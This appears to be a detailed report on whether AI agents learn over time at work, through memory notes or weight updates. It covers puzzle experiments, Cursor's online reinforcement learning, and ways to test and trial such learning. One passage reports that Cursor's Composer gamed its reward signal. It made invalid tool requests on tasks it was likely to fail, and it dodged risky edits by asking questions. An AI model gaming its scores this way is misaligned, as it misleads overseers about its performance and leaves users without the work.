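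The researchers then gave the harness explicit guidance to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it under the rule's label and try it first when the rule appeared again. GLM's share learned during the 200 puzzles rose from 0.12 to 0.62. At its high effort setting, GPT-6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, saved between 0.62 and 0.72 on familiar rules in three harnesses with guidance, and nothing measurable without it. On a harder set of puzzles, Kimi K3.1 Pro's share learned rose from 0.04 to 0.66.

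So the harnesses could already remember well. But the researchers had worked out the most important lesson themselves, what kind of thing to remember, and put it in the guidance. An office would need someone to do the same for its own work. Guidance alone didn't help Qwen either, which suggests that a small model may need more than good instructions.

Useful notes did not always reach the model. Prime-agent, the harness mentioned earlier, displayed the right rule on only about a quarter of returns. When the rule was missing, GLM used 23.7 percent of its feedback budget, about the same as with its memory wiped. When the rule was displayed, GLM used 10.6 percent, less than half as much.

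Another harness, openclaw, has a consolidation step that can promote an entry into the file the agent reads every session, but only after the agent has searched for that entry repeatedly with different queries. This step never promoted anything. When asked to save liberally, openclaw produced 190 notes over three runs, but in the logs of 329 returning puzzles, the model opened a note named for the puzzle only once.

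The notes seem to have displaced useful work in hermes-agent, the harness mentioned earlier whose saved skills held mostly general advice. It requires the model to load any skill that matches the task, and the model then ran code only about twice per puzzle, compared with eight to 15 times when its memory was wiped. At the lowest effort setting, the model solved 52 percent of the returning puzzles when it had loaded something about that puzzle and 81 percent of the rest. Harder puzzles may have had more notes, though, and overall the memory neither helped nor hurt measurably.

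Technical faults may have made the harnesses look a little worse. Prime-agent's built-in tool for reviewing its memory failed to load, and openclaw's memory search couldn't reach the service it needed. Fixing these faults in partial reruns made no clear difference. Lenton's employer builds agent systems but none of the three harnesses, so it could benefit from their poor results. However, the researchers have published the code and the records of every run.

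### What changed weights added on unseen rules

On unseen rules, training reduced Qwen's use of feedback from 84.7 percent of the budget to 60.4 percent, which is the saving of 0.29 in the table. Qwen solved 49 of the 100 puzzles after training, up from 19. GLM's ordinary notes produced a saving of about 0.08 on unseen rules, but the researchers needed dozens of extra test runs to be sure of it.

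The weight learner had an advantage because GLM was teaching it, so the researchers also had GLM write notes for Qwen. GLM played all 200 puzzles with the guidance and left its programs and notes for Qwen. Qwen, with the same guidance, saved 0.34 on familiar rules but nothing on unseen ones. GLM then wrote a letter with what it thought would most help with future puzzles. The harness included the letter in every request, but it didn't help with unseen rules either. Finally, the researchers put all 71 of GLM's saved files, about 89,000 tokens, into every request. Qwen's saving on familiar rules rose to 0.64, slightly more than it got from training, but its saving on unseen rules was still only 0.02.

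This is good evidence that retrieval was the main problem on familiar rules and that something else prevented transfer. But GLM gave the two learners very different amounts of teaching. For the adapter, it supplied its own response, including its reasoning, at about 21,000 points in Qwen's games. These responses totaled 21.3 million tokens, 162 times as much as Qwen's context could hold. The ability to absorb that much is a real advantage of weights, but it means the experiment compared a handbook with thousands of individual corrections.

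The notes may also have been the wrong kind for transfer. All the rules are built from the same 160 basic operations, so a learner could in principle save the operations and combine them in new ways. When the researchers asked GLM to build such a collection, it saved 75 functions, but only one appeared in more than one program. They then gave GLM the real operations, but it used them in fewer than one puzzle in ten and saved nothing. A model that used the collection more effectively might have done better.

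Part of what Qwen learned in training was how to use the harness. Before training, it abandoned about two thirds of the test puzzles, usually because its replies contained no action the harness could read. In a simple loop without the harness, the same untrained model used only about 74 percent of its budget on unseen rules. Compared with that baseline, the trained model saved roughly 0.18. Giving untrained Qwen the page of playing advice that GLM had read saved 0.09, and training saved a further 0.19. Both comparisons suggest that around two thirds of the transfer came from something other than learning to use the harness.

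The trained student, Qwen, was also still far worse than its teacher, GLM. With its memory wiped, GLM used 23 percent of its budget on unseen rules and solved 94 of the 100 puzzles. A firm that cared only about results would use GLM and skip the training. Qwen costs about a seventeenth as much per output token, so training it could make sense for a large volume of routine work. But the experiment doesn't show how much weight learning would add to an already strong model, which is what most firms would want to know.

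### Learning without a teacher

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which would have removed the need for a teacher. Qwen learned only from the puzzles it solved, and it stalled after a few early successes. They then tried self-distillation, in which the model sees the teacher's move and trains to produce it without help. Qwen often mistook the move for one it had already made, learned that mistake, and played worse than before.

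The method that worked, called DAgger, needs a stronger model whose reasoning the trainer can read, and the best model on the market has no such teacher. A stronger model would also be little help with a firm's unstated practices. A trainer could use GLM to teach a weaker model to read an invoice properly, but GLM has no information that one supplier's invoices go to a particular manager, so it too would send them to the department head. Somebody at the firm would still have to provide the correction.

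Training was also expensive for the amount learned. Of the 177 training runs over the 200 puzzles, 152 left the adapter unchanged because none of the changes tried improved it. Computing cost $1,182 and GLM's teaching cost $71, or about $6 per puzzle in total, excluding the cost of running the trained model. In the earlier invoice example, memory prevented $300 worth of mistakes a month. Even if training prevented as many, it would take more than four months to pay for itself.

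### Pooling what several users teach

Patel's argument for rapid progress depends on combining what many copies of an agent learn. Lenton and colleagues tested a small version of this by having one system serve two or four users at once, each with their own 25 rules. Qwen's saving on unseen rules rose from 0.29 with one user to 0.40 with two, and was 0.39 with four.

The researchers suspected that the training schedule had caused the plateau, because it stopped each run after a fixed number of steps without improvement, regardless of how much data had accumulated. They retrained the adapter from scratch on all the data from the four users' games, and the saving reached 0.46. More users brought more puzzles and more variety, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The program library still saved nothing on unseen rules, however many users it served.

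Pooling also reduced the cost of training and teaching from about $1,250 for a single user to about $500 per user for four. But this was an easy case, because every user's puzzles used the same basic operations and no user's rule was wrong for another. Pooling could be harder across firms, since two firms' approval habits could contradict each other.

### Weight learning in products

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models on its users' reactions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is:

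`0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25`

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model trained on these scores learns to hold back when its suggestion is probably wrong. The method requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can calculate the next. At the time, Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

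The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model improved mostly by leaving out bad suggestions. Programmers would welcome that, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to write code it couldn't write before.

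By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' responses into scores, updates all the model's weights, and tests the new version for any serious loss of skill before releasing it. In a live comparison, the agent's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small and Cursor gives no margins of error, but it measured them in real use.

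Composer also learned some bad habits from the scores. At first Cursor discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a low score. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed and fixed both problems. An invoice agent trained to avoid complaints could similarly learn to send every difficult invoice back with a question, which would keep its measured error rate low.

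Other companies move more slowly. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its Copilot suggestions, and tests them offline, then on its own staff, then in live trials with users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This means a good suggestion can be counted as rejected because the programmer stopped to answer the phone. Such errors may average out with enough data, but a small office wouldn't have enough.

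Cursor's results can't show whether months in one workplace make an agent more capable, because every customer gets the same updated weights. If someone compared an agent she had used for six months with a new installation, both would run the latest version, so the weight updates would not contribute to any difference between them. The memory-off control would not detect the effect of these updates either, unless the vendor supplied an old copy of the model. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would be closer to the claim in dispute.

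### Changing weights during a task

Some research systems update their weights while they work. In their survey of the field, Lenton and colleagues note that the strongest systems on the original ARC puzzles adapt their weights to the task and then discard the change. This method, called test-time training, can raise a score without leaving any learned memory for the next job. They also mention Self-Direction, a 2026 method that turns an agent's written reflections on its work into an adapter. It combines notes with weight learning, but its tests repeated the same tasks at most three times.

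Google has tried building the memory into the model. Transformer describes Titans, a design with a small module that changes its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. In a later design, Nested Learning, some layers change quickly and others change slowly to protect older knowledge. HOPE, the model built on it, has at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of what a leading commercial model has. Google showed that HOPE forgets less than standard designs, but didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

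### What holds weight learning back

Lenton and colleagues found no measurable forgetting in Continual-ARC. With four users, the trained model saved 0.55 on the rules it had practised most recently and 0.47 on the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But each round of training used every game played so far, which is practical for a few hundred puzzles and much less so for years of work. The research they survey is less encouraging about longer sequences. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than imitation learning, but one study found that it still causes severe forgetting when a model learns tasks one after another.

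Replaying old work also makes privacy harder to protect, because the vendor has to keep the records, including any supplier contracts and salary details in them. If a client later asks the firm to erase its data, the firm can delete a note in seconds, but a model trained on that data has no corresponding line to delete. The safe course is to discard the adapter and train it again without the client's records. Pooling adds the risk that one customer's information will appear in another's answers, and Continual-ARC doesn't measure such leaks. In the talk *Continual Learning*, Karanam, the founder of a start-up in this field, covers ways to learn from customers' interactions without training on their data and encourages companies to get comfortable with open-weight models.

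Most workplaces also produce very little feedback. An office that processes 1,000 invoices a month would need more than 33,000 years to process as many invoices as Tab handles requests in a day. Continual-ARC shows that a model can learn from 200 puzzles, but only because GLM provided thousands of detailed answers. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

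Giving each customer a separate adapter would keep their data apart and let their practices differ. The expense is in training and checking each adapter rather than storing it, since Transformer puts an adapter's size at about that of a short phone video. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists what a business would need before allowing routine updates, including protection against deliberately corrupted data, a record of what changed, and a way to undo it. The newsletter guesses that weight learning will first be adopted in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback. Cursor's business fits that description well, but the accounts office doesn't.

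An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on. When the vendor releases a better model, a firm can copy its folder of notes across the same day, but it has to retrain and retest the adapter. Safety checks need repeating as well. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that if a model keeps learning after release, the tests it passed beforehand may no longer be valid. A vendor with 5,000 customers and weekly updates would have 5,000 slightly different models to check every week.

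## Testing whether an agent has picked up a company's unstated practices

An agent can retain a lesson from one job to the next in notes or in changed weights, and a tester can check for the lesson without knowing which the agent used. One of the clearest signs is that the agent starts to follow an unstated practice without a reminder.

Most improvements have several possible causes, such as a better model or clearer instructions. But an agent can't learn an unwritten practice, such as sending one supplier's invoices to a particular manager, from the vendor's training or the firm's written procedures. If the agent sends the invoices to that manager, it either guessed or learned the practice from something it saw at the firm.

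The test therefore has to make guessing unlikely, which is easiest with practices that have no obvious reason behind them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), probably the closest published test, uses deliberately arbitrary rules. The agent enters a simulated café or shop, drawn as a grid, where everyone follows one hidden rule, such as which door to leave by or how the queue bends. The agent has its own errands, and anyone who breaks the rule gets a visible red mark. After 200 steps, the agent takes its written belief about the rule into a new set of errands, and it passes only if it finishes them without breaking the rule. The shortest route always breaks the rule, so a planner that ignored the rule never passed. Claude Opus 5 passed 55.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 percent. When told the rule, Sol passed 90.7 percent of the time, so most of its earlier failures came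 from not working out the rule.

### Drawing up the list of practices

Asking experienced staff to recite their unwritten rules may not reveal much. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) points out that such interviews depend on people putting their reasoning into words, which is hard for much of what they know. Asking about specific cases should help. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) discusses the repertory grid, an interview technique from psychology in which people compare examples. An interviewer could show an accounts clerk three invoices and ask which two she would treat alike and how the third differs. Her answer may reveal the supplier's exception even if she has never thought of it as a rule.

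Testers can also find unstated practices in old corrections. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, went through 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases where they could match a correction to the behaviour that prompted it. Rejected work can be just as useful. *Learning to Commit* (2026) reports that software maintainers often reject working code because it feels alien to the project. Each such rejection points to a convention the contributor missed, and the tester can ask the maintainer what it was.

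The tester then writes down the correct action for each practice and a plausible wrong one, in this example "send it to the manager" and "send it to the department head". If two experienced people disagree about which is correct, the tester should remove the practice from the list, because no agent could satisfy both people.

The test should also exclude practices that a new agent could find for itself. Checking the official procedures isn't enough, because records can reveal a practice that nobody has put into words. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recovers a software project's implicit conventions from its files and change history. In the accounts office, past approvals may show where the supplier's invoices go. The tester should give a new agent everything it could normally reach and ask it to look for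 such practices. If the new agent finds the practice, an older agent's compliance is not evidence of months of learning.

To remove the guessable practices, the tester runs the memory-off control several times on each practice and drops any that the control follows more often than chance. Models often guess correctly. When Zhou and colleagues removed 29 preferences from the instructions and tested six models, the models still followed 31.6 percent of them.

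*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts a hidden rule for its benchmark only if the model can't name it beforehand but can work it out from the feedback once it knows what kind of rule to look for. An office test needs a similar check, because the feedback may not contain enough information to work out the practice. For example, if the department head returns the invoice with only the words "not mine", even a bright new employee couldn't tell where it should go.

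### What the agent may see, and how to count exposures

An agent might learn a practice from a correction, a piece of rejected work or an example of the job done properly, and these provide very different amounts of information. A correction such as "This supplier's invoices always go to the manager" states the whole rule, while a returned invoice shows only that one action was wrong. The tester has to decide in advance which of these the agent will get.

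It also matters whether the agent or a person works out the practice. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* describes a demonstration with made-up sales data in which a user complains that an order count looks too high. The software flagged that the agent might have counted test orders, but left the question to a human reviewer, who confirmed the rule and approved the lesson. With three such lessons in memory, the agent did better on 33 new questions than an identical agent without them. This shows that the agent could apply company rules a person had confirmed, but gives little evidence about whether it would have found them alone.

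Current agents seem to learn mainly from their own mistakes. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the agents' beliefs improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw someone else get a red mark, and hardly at all after they watched others behave correctly. In one run, Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It watched other agents ignore this rule 173 times without penalty, and revised its belief only after it got a red mark itself. The human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. An invoice agent that learns as Sol did might read a year of correctly routed invoices and still not learn the routing rule until it misroutes one and is corrected. Running the test once with corrections and once with only good examples would show whether an agent depends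 on corrections in this way.

People also correct only part of what they dislike. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) simulates "weak" users, who fix only a few of the problems in each draft. If a manager reroutes an invoice but leaves its wrong cost code unchanged, the agent gets evidence about routing but not about cost codes.

The test needs a rule about questions, because an agent that can ask "Who approves this?" may follow an unstated practice on its first day with no memory. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent reconstructed undocumented descriptions of database tables by questioning simulated employees, and it recovered 94.9 percent of the information. A reasonable compromise is to allow questions while the agent is learning, count each answer as an exposure, and forbid questions during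 the test.

An exposure is one opportunity for the agent to see evidence of the practice. After each exposure, the tester gives several copies of the agent a new invoice from the supplier, with no reminder, and then discards the copies so that the agent doesn't learn from the test. With two possible recipients, five random guesses are all correct about 3 percent of the time, so the tester might count the practice as learned when five copies all choose the manager and the control with memory turned off doesn't. The results have to include practices the agent never learns, because leaving them out would make the agent seem to learn faster than it does. The tester can still calculate the median number of exposures needed if the agent learns more than half of the practices on the list.

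More exposures may not help much. In Li and colleagues' test, the stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off well short of perfect, even though the models kept breaking the rule and getting red marks.

### The controls

The memory-off control shows what the agent can guess or find within the current job. A second control tells the agent every practice outright, because an agent can know a rule and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues found that putting all the rules in the context raised compliance from 31.6 percent to only 55.0 percent. An agent using Mem0, which retrieved the old corrections, reached 42.5 percent, a little under half of that improvement (10.9 of 23.4 points). The second control shows that memory was not to blame for all of Mem0's remaining failures, because agents broke many of the same rules with the text in front of them.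 Compliance reached 70.1 percent when the researchers turned each rule into explicit criteria and checked the agent's work against them. All the preferences came from a single user, so the figures may not carry over to an office.

Comparing the agent with new human employees shows whether the evidence is good enough to learn the practices from, and how quickly a person can learn them. The employees have to see the same invoices and returned work as the agent, without colleagues explaining the practices to them. The comparison needs several employees because people differ. Li and colleagues report human success of 88 percent, but that figure uses the best performance on each of 25 rules. With 50 people trying two rules each, about four people attempted each rule, and a typical newcomer would presumably do worse than the best of four.

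Agents may already match people in short tests of this kind. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes an office game in which players learn which actions each type of boss prefers and which it treats as taboo. The top human's best score over five rounds was 91.2, and Claude Code with Opus 5 averaged a best score of 90.3. The agent also learned faster, averaging 63.8 over the five rounds against the human's 44.5. Both did best in the last round, so the game ended before either had clearly stopped improving.

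The remaining control is a second simulated company with the opposite practices. Suppose a model that has learned nothing chooses the manager 70 percent of the time. It will score 70 percent in a company where the manager is correct and 30 percent in one where the department head is correct, for an average of 50 percent. Any prior preference will cancel out in this way, provided the model sees nothing that distinguishes the two companies. An agent that learns will score well in both. This control needs a simulation because a real firm can't reverse its habits for a test. The second company can reuse the first one's invoices and documents as long as the corrections differ.

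### A worked example with 20 practices

Suppose the final list has 20 practices, each with two possible actions. The practices include the supplier's exception, which cost code courier charges go under, and whether to chase a late payment by email or telephone. The tester checks each practice once, on a date fixed in advance, because checking every week and reporting the best week would make a high score by chance more likely.

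An agent that guesses gets 10 right on average. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 1,140 have exactly 17 right, 190 have 18, 20 have 19 and one has all 20, so:

`P(17 or more) = (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013`

An agent that guessed every answer would score 17 or higher about once in 780 tests, so a score of 17 is strong evidence that the agent has learned something. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky, so the score probably overstates how many practices the agent has learned. An agent that knows k practices and guesses the rest would score k + (20 − k)/2 on average, which equals 17 when k is 14.

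A score below 17 doesn't show that the agent learned nothing. An agent that knows 8 of the practices will get 14 right on average, and has only about a 7 percent chance of reaching 17. Detecting that much learning reliably takes a longer list of practices.

The calculation also assumes that the practices are independent and that guesses are right half the time. If the list consists of four habits, each written down in five versions, an agent that guesses the four habits gets all 20 right one time in 16, nearly 50 times the probability given above. If the practices are slightly guessable, so that an untrained agent gets each one right 60 percent of the time, the chance of 17 or more rises to about 0.016. The memory-off control and the opposite company are meant to detect guessable practices, but only someone who knows the office can tell whether several items on the list are the same habit.

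### Whether the agent has learned the right rule

An agent can pass all these checks by memorising exceptions. Suppose invoices from four suppliers go to the manager because all four work on a building contract she runs. After two corrections, the agent might note the two suppliers' names, or it might work out that the contract is the reason and note that instead. Either note handles the first two suppliers correctly, but only the note about the contract helps when an invoice from the third arrives.

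Qiu and colleagues designed their benchmark around this difference. In one example, the agent writes a program that counts flights for an expenses audit, leaving out flights on airlines in "review queue B8". The task reveals that Lufthansa is in the queue, and corrections then reveal that Thai Airways is too and that ITA Airways isn't. The hidden category is the founding members of Star Alliance, and the test includes founding members that no correction has mentioned, such as United Airlines.

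A memory method called ACE, using GPT-6 Luna, handled the corrected airlines and their equivalents properly 92.5 percent of the time, but the unmentioned members only 12.2 percent of the time. Its notes were mostly lists of exceptions. It passed 95 percent of the practice rounds but solved only 8 percent of the test cases that needed the general rule. With the stronger GPT-6 Sol, the same method solved about 60 percent of those cases, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that better models will learn more from each correction. The Luna results also show that measuring compliance on cases like those already corrected can give a weak learner a high score.

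Instructions helped Luna substantially only when they revealed part of the answer. Telling it to look for the category behind each example raised ACE's overall accuracy by 2.5 points. Telling it that the labels stood for well-known named groups raised accuracy by 19 points. An office usually can't give the second kind of hint, because nobody knows beforehand what its unstated practices have in common. Its groupings are also private, whereas Star Alliance appeared in the model's training data.

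The tester should therefore add three cases to each practice that has a wider reason behind it. An invoice from the third supplier shows whether the agent extends the practice to a new case. An invoice from a supplier with a similar name that isn't part of the contract shows whether the agent applies the practice too broadly. In the third case, the manager hands the contract to a colleague. The tester counts how many exposures the agent needs before it switches, then checks some weeks later that it hasn't gone back.

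*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) includes all three kinds of case among 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. In each, an agent receives corrections while working on one company and is then asked about another. The agent complied with 10 percent of the requirements without memory and 95 percent with the paper's best system, which turns corrections into short commands and displays each one at the step where it applies. The table gives the scores for the relevant groups of scenarios.

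| What the scenarios test | Number | No memory | Search of past sessions | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a practice to the right new cases | 3 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Recognising exceptions | 3 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Staying within a practice's limits | 8 | 50% | 65% | 96% |
| Following changed or withdrawn practices | 9 | 7% | 81% | 97% |

The agent without memory does well in the first three rows because the correct response is often not to apply a practice, and an agent that has learned nothing never applies one. A good score on limits is therefore evidence of learning only if the agent also follows the practice where it applies. Three of the other memory systems scored below the agent without memory on the third row, which suggests they were applying lessons too widely. The 95 percent score is probably too high, because the same two researchers built the benchmark and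 improved their system on it through five versions. Two of the rows also rest on only three scenarios each.

### Inference from the context or lasting memory

Quick compliance may show only that the model reads its context well. The email thread under the new invoice may mention the manager, or last month's ledger may carry her initials. Inferring a practice from such clues is useful, but a new agent could do it equally well. Agents also don't always make such inferences successfully. In *WordInferBench* (2026), agents had to edit documents to match formatting that they could only infer from the rest of the file, and every system did worse than when the instructions described the formatting.

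The two explanations predict different results once the clues are gone. The tester waits until the agent has done some unrelated jobs, starts a new session, and runs the same invoice under four conditions:

| | Old corrections and records in view | Old corrections and records removed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on | Inference and memory can both help | Only lasting memory can help |
| Memory off | Only inference can help | The agent has to guess |

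The difference between the two results in the right-hand column is the effect of lasting memory. If the agent does no better than its control there, its earlier compliance came from the context. If it does well there but the two results in the left-hand column are equal, it has learned the practice, though its memory adds little while the records are available. The tester must remove only material that a new agent would also have. The agent keeps its own store, even if that contains a full copy of the old emails, because keeping that copy is a form of learned memory.

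Vahdat and Vaezipoor ran part of this comparison. On 54 of their scenarios, they left the original conversation in the context, and the agent complied with 69 percent of the requirements without any memory system. An agent can evidently produce much of what looks like learning by inferring from corrections it can still see. Adding their memory system raised compliance to 90 percent even though the corrections were already in the context, so part of the system's benefit comes from getting the agent to act on corrections rather than from helping it remember them.

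For the right-hand column, the best evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues. Simulated users corrected agents during a learning period, then the researchers froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in every round without memory, in 93.0 percent of rounds with Mem0 and in 39.2 percent with the researchers' own system. Showing Sol the rules this system had learned was enough to reduce that share to 55.5 percent, and checking and correcting its work produced the rest of the reduction. Lasting memory can therefore substantially change an agent's behaviour, although the users were simulated and the learning period covered only eight scenarios.

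### How close the published tests come

No published study appears to have run the whole test, in which an agent works in one company for months, the list of practices is fixed beforehand, a new employee learns from the same evidence, and a second company has the opposite habits. Each of the studies above covers part of it, mostly over a few corrections or a few hundred steps. In Li and colleagues' test, the rule never changed and every violation drew an immediate public penalty, which is much clearer feedback than an agent would get in an accounts office.

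Most simulated workplaces don't measure whether an agent has picked up unstated practices, though they would be the natural place to test it. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) puts agents through 50 changing workplace scenarios. The best model succeeded in 35 percent of cases, but that figure reflects general competence as much as learning. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that two other simulated companies create or reset the environment for each task and have no history of past operations, so an agent has few company habits to discover. *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer because its tasks draw partly on users' preferences and professional conventions, but its overall pass rate combines these with tool skills, strategy and the reuse of earlier files.

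It is also unclear how much an agent gains in effective capability by following more of a firm's practices. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Sol's violations fell by 61 percentage points, but its task score went from 77.8 to 78.5, well within the margin of error. Feedback about the quality of the work raised scores more. After learning from 60 earlier coding tasks, Sol's first attempts at new ones improved from 37.0 to 38.6, and its final versions, after comments from a simulated user, improved from 62.8 to 68.2. When He and colleagues gave three coding models a project's conventions, each produced working code on between 7 and 11 more of 121 tasks, too few to rule out chance. An invoice agent is plainly more useful if it learns who should receive each invoice, because sending it to the right person is the whole job. An agent that writes reports may save a director some irritation by learning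 which heading style she likes, but otherwise be little more useful.

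## Measuring the effect in a working company

An agent that has learned many of a firm's habits may still save its staff little time, so someone also has to measure the work itself. But while the agent gathers experience, the vendor releases better models, staff get used to the agent, and the IT department connects new tools. Any of these can reduce mistakes, so a chart of mistakes per month can't show how much of a drop came from learning.

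A randomised trial can separate the effect of memory from the effects of other changes. Suppose a retailer has accounts teams in 120 branches, each with its own invoice agent. It turns memory on for 60 teams chosen at random, while the other 60 use the same agent without it. A new model or a busy Christmas affects both sets of teams alike, so if the difference between them is too large to be chance, memory is the likely cause.

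### Running the trial

The company should keep the model version fixed and use the same tools, instructions and permission settings in both groups. If the vendor withdraws the model partway through, both groups should switch on the same day. The company should report the months before and after the switch separately, because memory can help one model much more than another, as the NetHack results showed.

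Each team in the memory group needs its own store. Anthropic lets several agents share a store, and its example is a company-wide store that agents can only read, alongside smaller ones they can also write to. During a trial, the company-wide text should stay unchanged so that lessons from one team don't spread to the others, and the control teams should get the same text.

The control group has to go without memory for months. Managers will be tempted to turn it on everywhere after a good first month, but if they do, nobody can find out whether the gain keeps growing, levels off or reverses. Promising the control teams memory on a fixed date may make the wait easier.

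To compare agents by length of experience, the company can give memory to 20 teams in January, 20 in March and 20 in May. At the beginning of July it will have agents with six, four and two months of experience, and 60 with none, all handling the same month's invoices. If the agents that started in May do as well as those that started in January, the extra months added little, as we would expect from Amodei's view. With only 20 teams in each batch, though, this comparison will detect only a large difference.

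Months of service can also be a poor measure of an agent's experience. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) says that the facts its Copilot agents store about a code repository expire after 28 days. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) explains that an agent that checks a fact and finds it useful can store it again, which restarts the 28-day period. A year-old installation may therefore hold only facts stored or renewed in the last 28 days. A firm should check for such limits before deciding how long to run a trial, and should record both how long each agent has been running and how many similar jobs it has done.

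Some teams will stop using the agent. If teams give up because the agent's memory is unhelpful and the company drops them from the results, memory will look better than it is. The company should keep counting those teams in their original group, at least for measures such as staff time per invoice, which it can record whether or not an agent did the work.

### Why teams and not tasks

Randomly assigning half the invoices to an agent with memory and half to one without would be simpler, but the two groups would affect each other. A clerk who sees the memory agent send a supplier's invoice to the right manager may mention that manager in her next request to the agent without memory, which then gets the invoice right too. The memory agent would also receive only half the corrections, so it would learn more slowly than in normal use.

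Jobs that use the same notes also tend to succeed or fail together. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026), a summary of a talk by Anthropic staff, warns that one agent's mistaken note in a company-wide memory can cause failures in every agent that reads it.

In GitHub Copilot, memory can easily affect the control group too. Users switch memory on for themselves, but the stored facts belong to the repository, and one Copilot feature can use facts that another has captured. Suppose a firm turns memory on for half the developers on a project. If a developer in the memory group asks Copilot to review code written by a colleague in the control group, the review may apply a stored convention and so improve the control group's work. The firm should therefore assign each repository, along with everyone who works on it, to a single group. On company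 plans, the feature stays off until an administrator enables it, which makes it easier to keep a control group.

### How many teams a trial needs

Suppose staff have to correct 30 percent of the agent's jobs, and the company wants to detect a fall to 24 percent. By convention, a trial should have at most a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. If every job were independent, each group would need this many jobs:

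`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855`

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. But jobs within a team aren't independent, because they share suppliers, staff and notes. The correlation ρ expresses how alike they are. It is 0 if teams don't differ in their underlying correction rates, and 1 if every job within a team turns out the same way. With m jobs per team, the trial needs more jobs by this factor:

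`1 + (m − 1) × ρ`

With 50 jobs per team and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Each group then needs about 2,950 jobs, or 59 teams, so the retail group has just enough branches. The table shows how the number of teams needed per group changes with the correlation and the size of the effect.

| Correlation within teams | Fall from 30% to 24% | Fall from 30% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 teams | 3 teams |
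| 0.01 | 26 teams | 4 teams |
| 0.05 | 59 teams | 9 teams |
| 0.10 | 101 teams | 14 teams |

Collecting more jobs from each team helps little. At a correlation of 0.05, the trial would need 43 teams per group even if each team supplied unlimited jobs. The 0.05 is an assumption. A firm can estimate its own correlation from past corrections, but memory may raise it, since one team may build up good notes and another misleading ones.

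Few firms have 118 comparable teams. A firm can reduce the number it needs by using each team's correction rate from before the trial to adjust for existing differences. If the earlier rates explain half of the lasting difference between teams, the requirement falls from 59 teams per group to about 38. The firm can also look only for a large effect. Detecting a halving of corrections, the earlier example of a change that a supervisor would notice, takes about nine teams per group, plus a few more because the formula underestimates the requirement for such small groups. So a firm with 25 teams could find out whether memory makes a noticeable difference, though it would probably miss a modest one.

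Memory starts empty, so it also matters when the company measures the gain. If the gain grows steadily from zero to six points over six months, it averages only three points, and detecting three points takes about four times as many jobs as detecting six. The company should decide in advance to judge the trial on its last month or two.

### What to count

Lorica suggests tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in as familiar work comes back. An office can break these down further:

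| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated corrections | Corrections of a mistake that the same team has corrected before, per 100 jobs | Staff may stop bothering to correct the agent |
| Human interventions | Approvals, interruptions and takeovers, each counted separately | Staff step in less as they come to trust the agent |
| Rework | Share of accepted jobs that somebody has to change within 30 days | Nobody may notice the error |
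| Time | Staff minutes per job, and hours from request to acceptance | A manager's slow reply can hide a faster agent |
| Cost | All use of the model, including writing and consolidating notes, plus staff wages | The vendor may change its prices |
| Accepted output | Jobs per week that staff accept | Staff may start to split work into smaller jobs |

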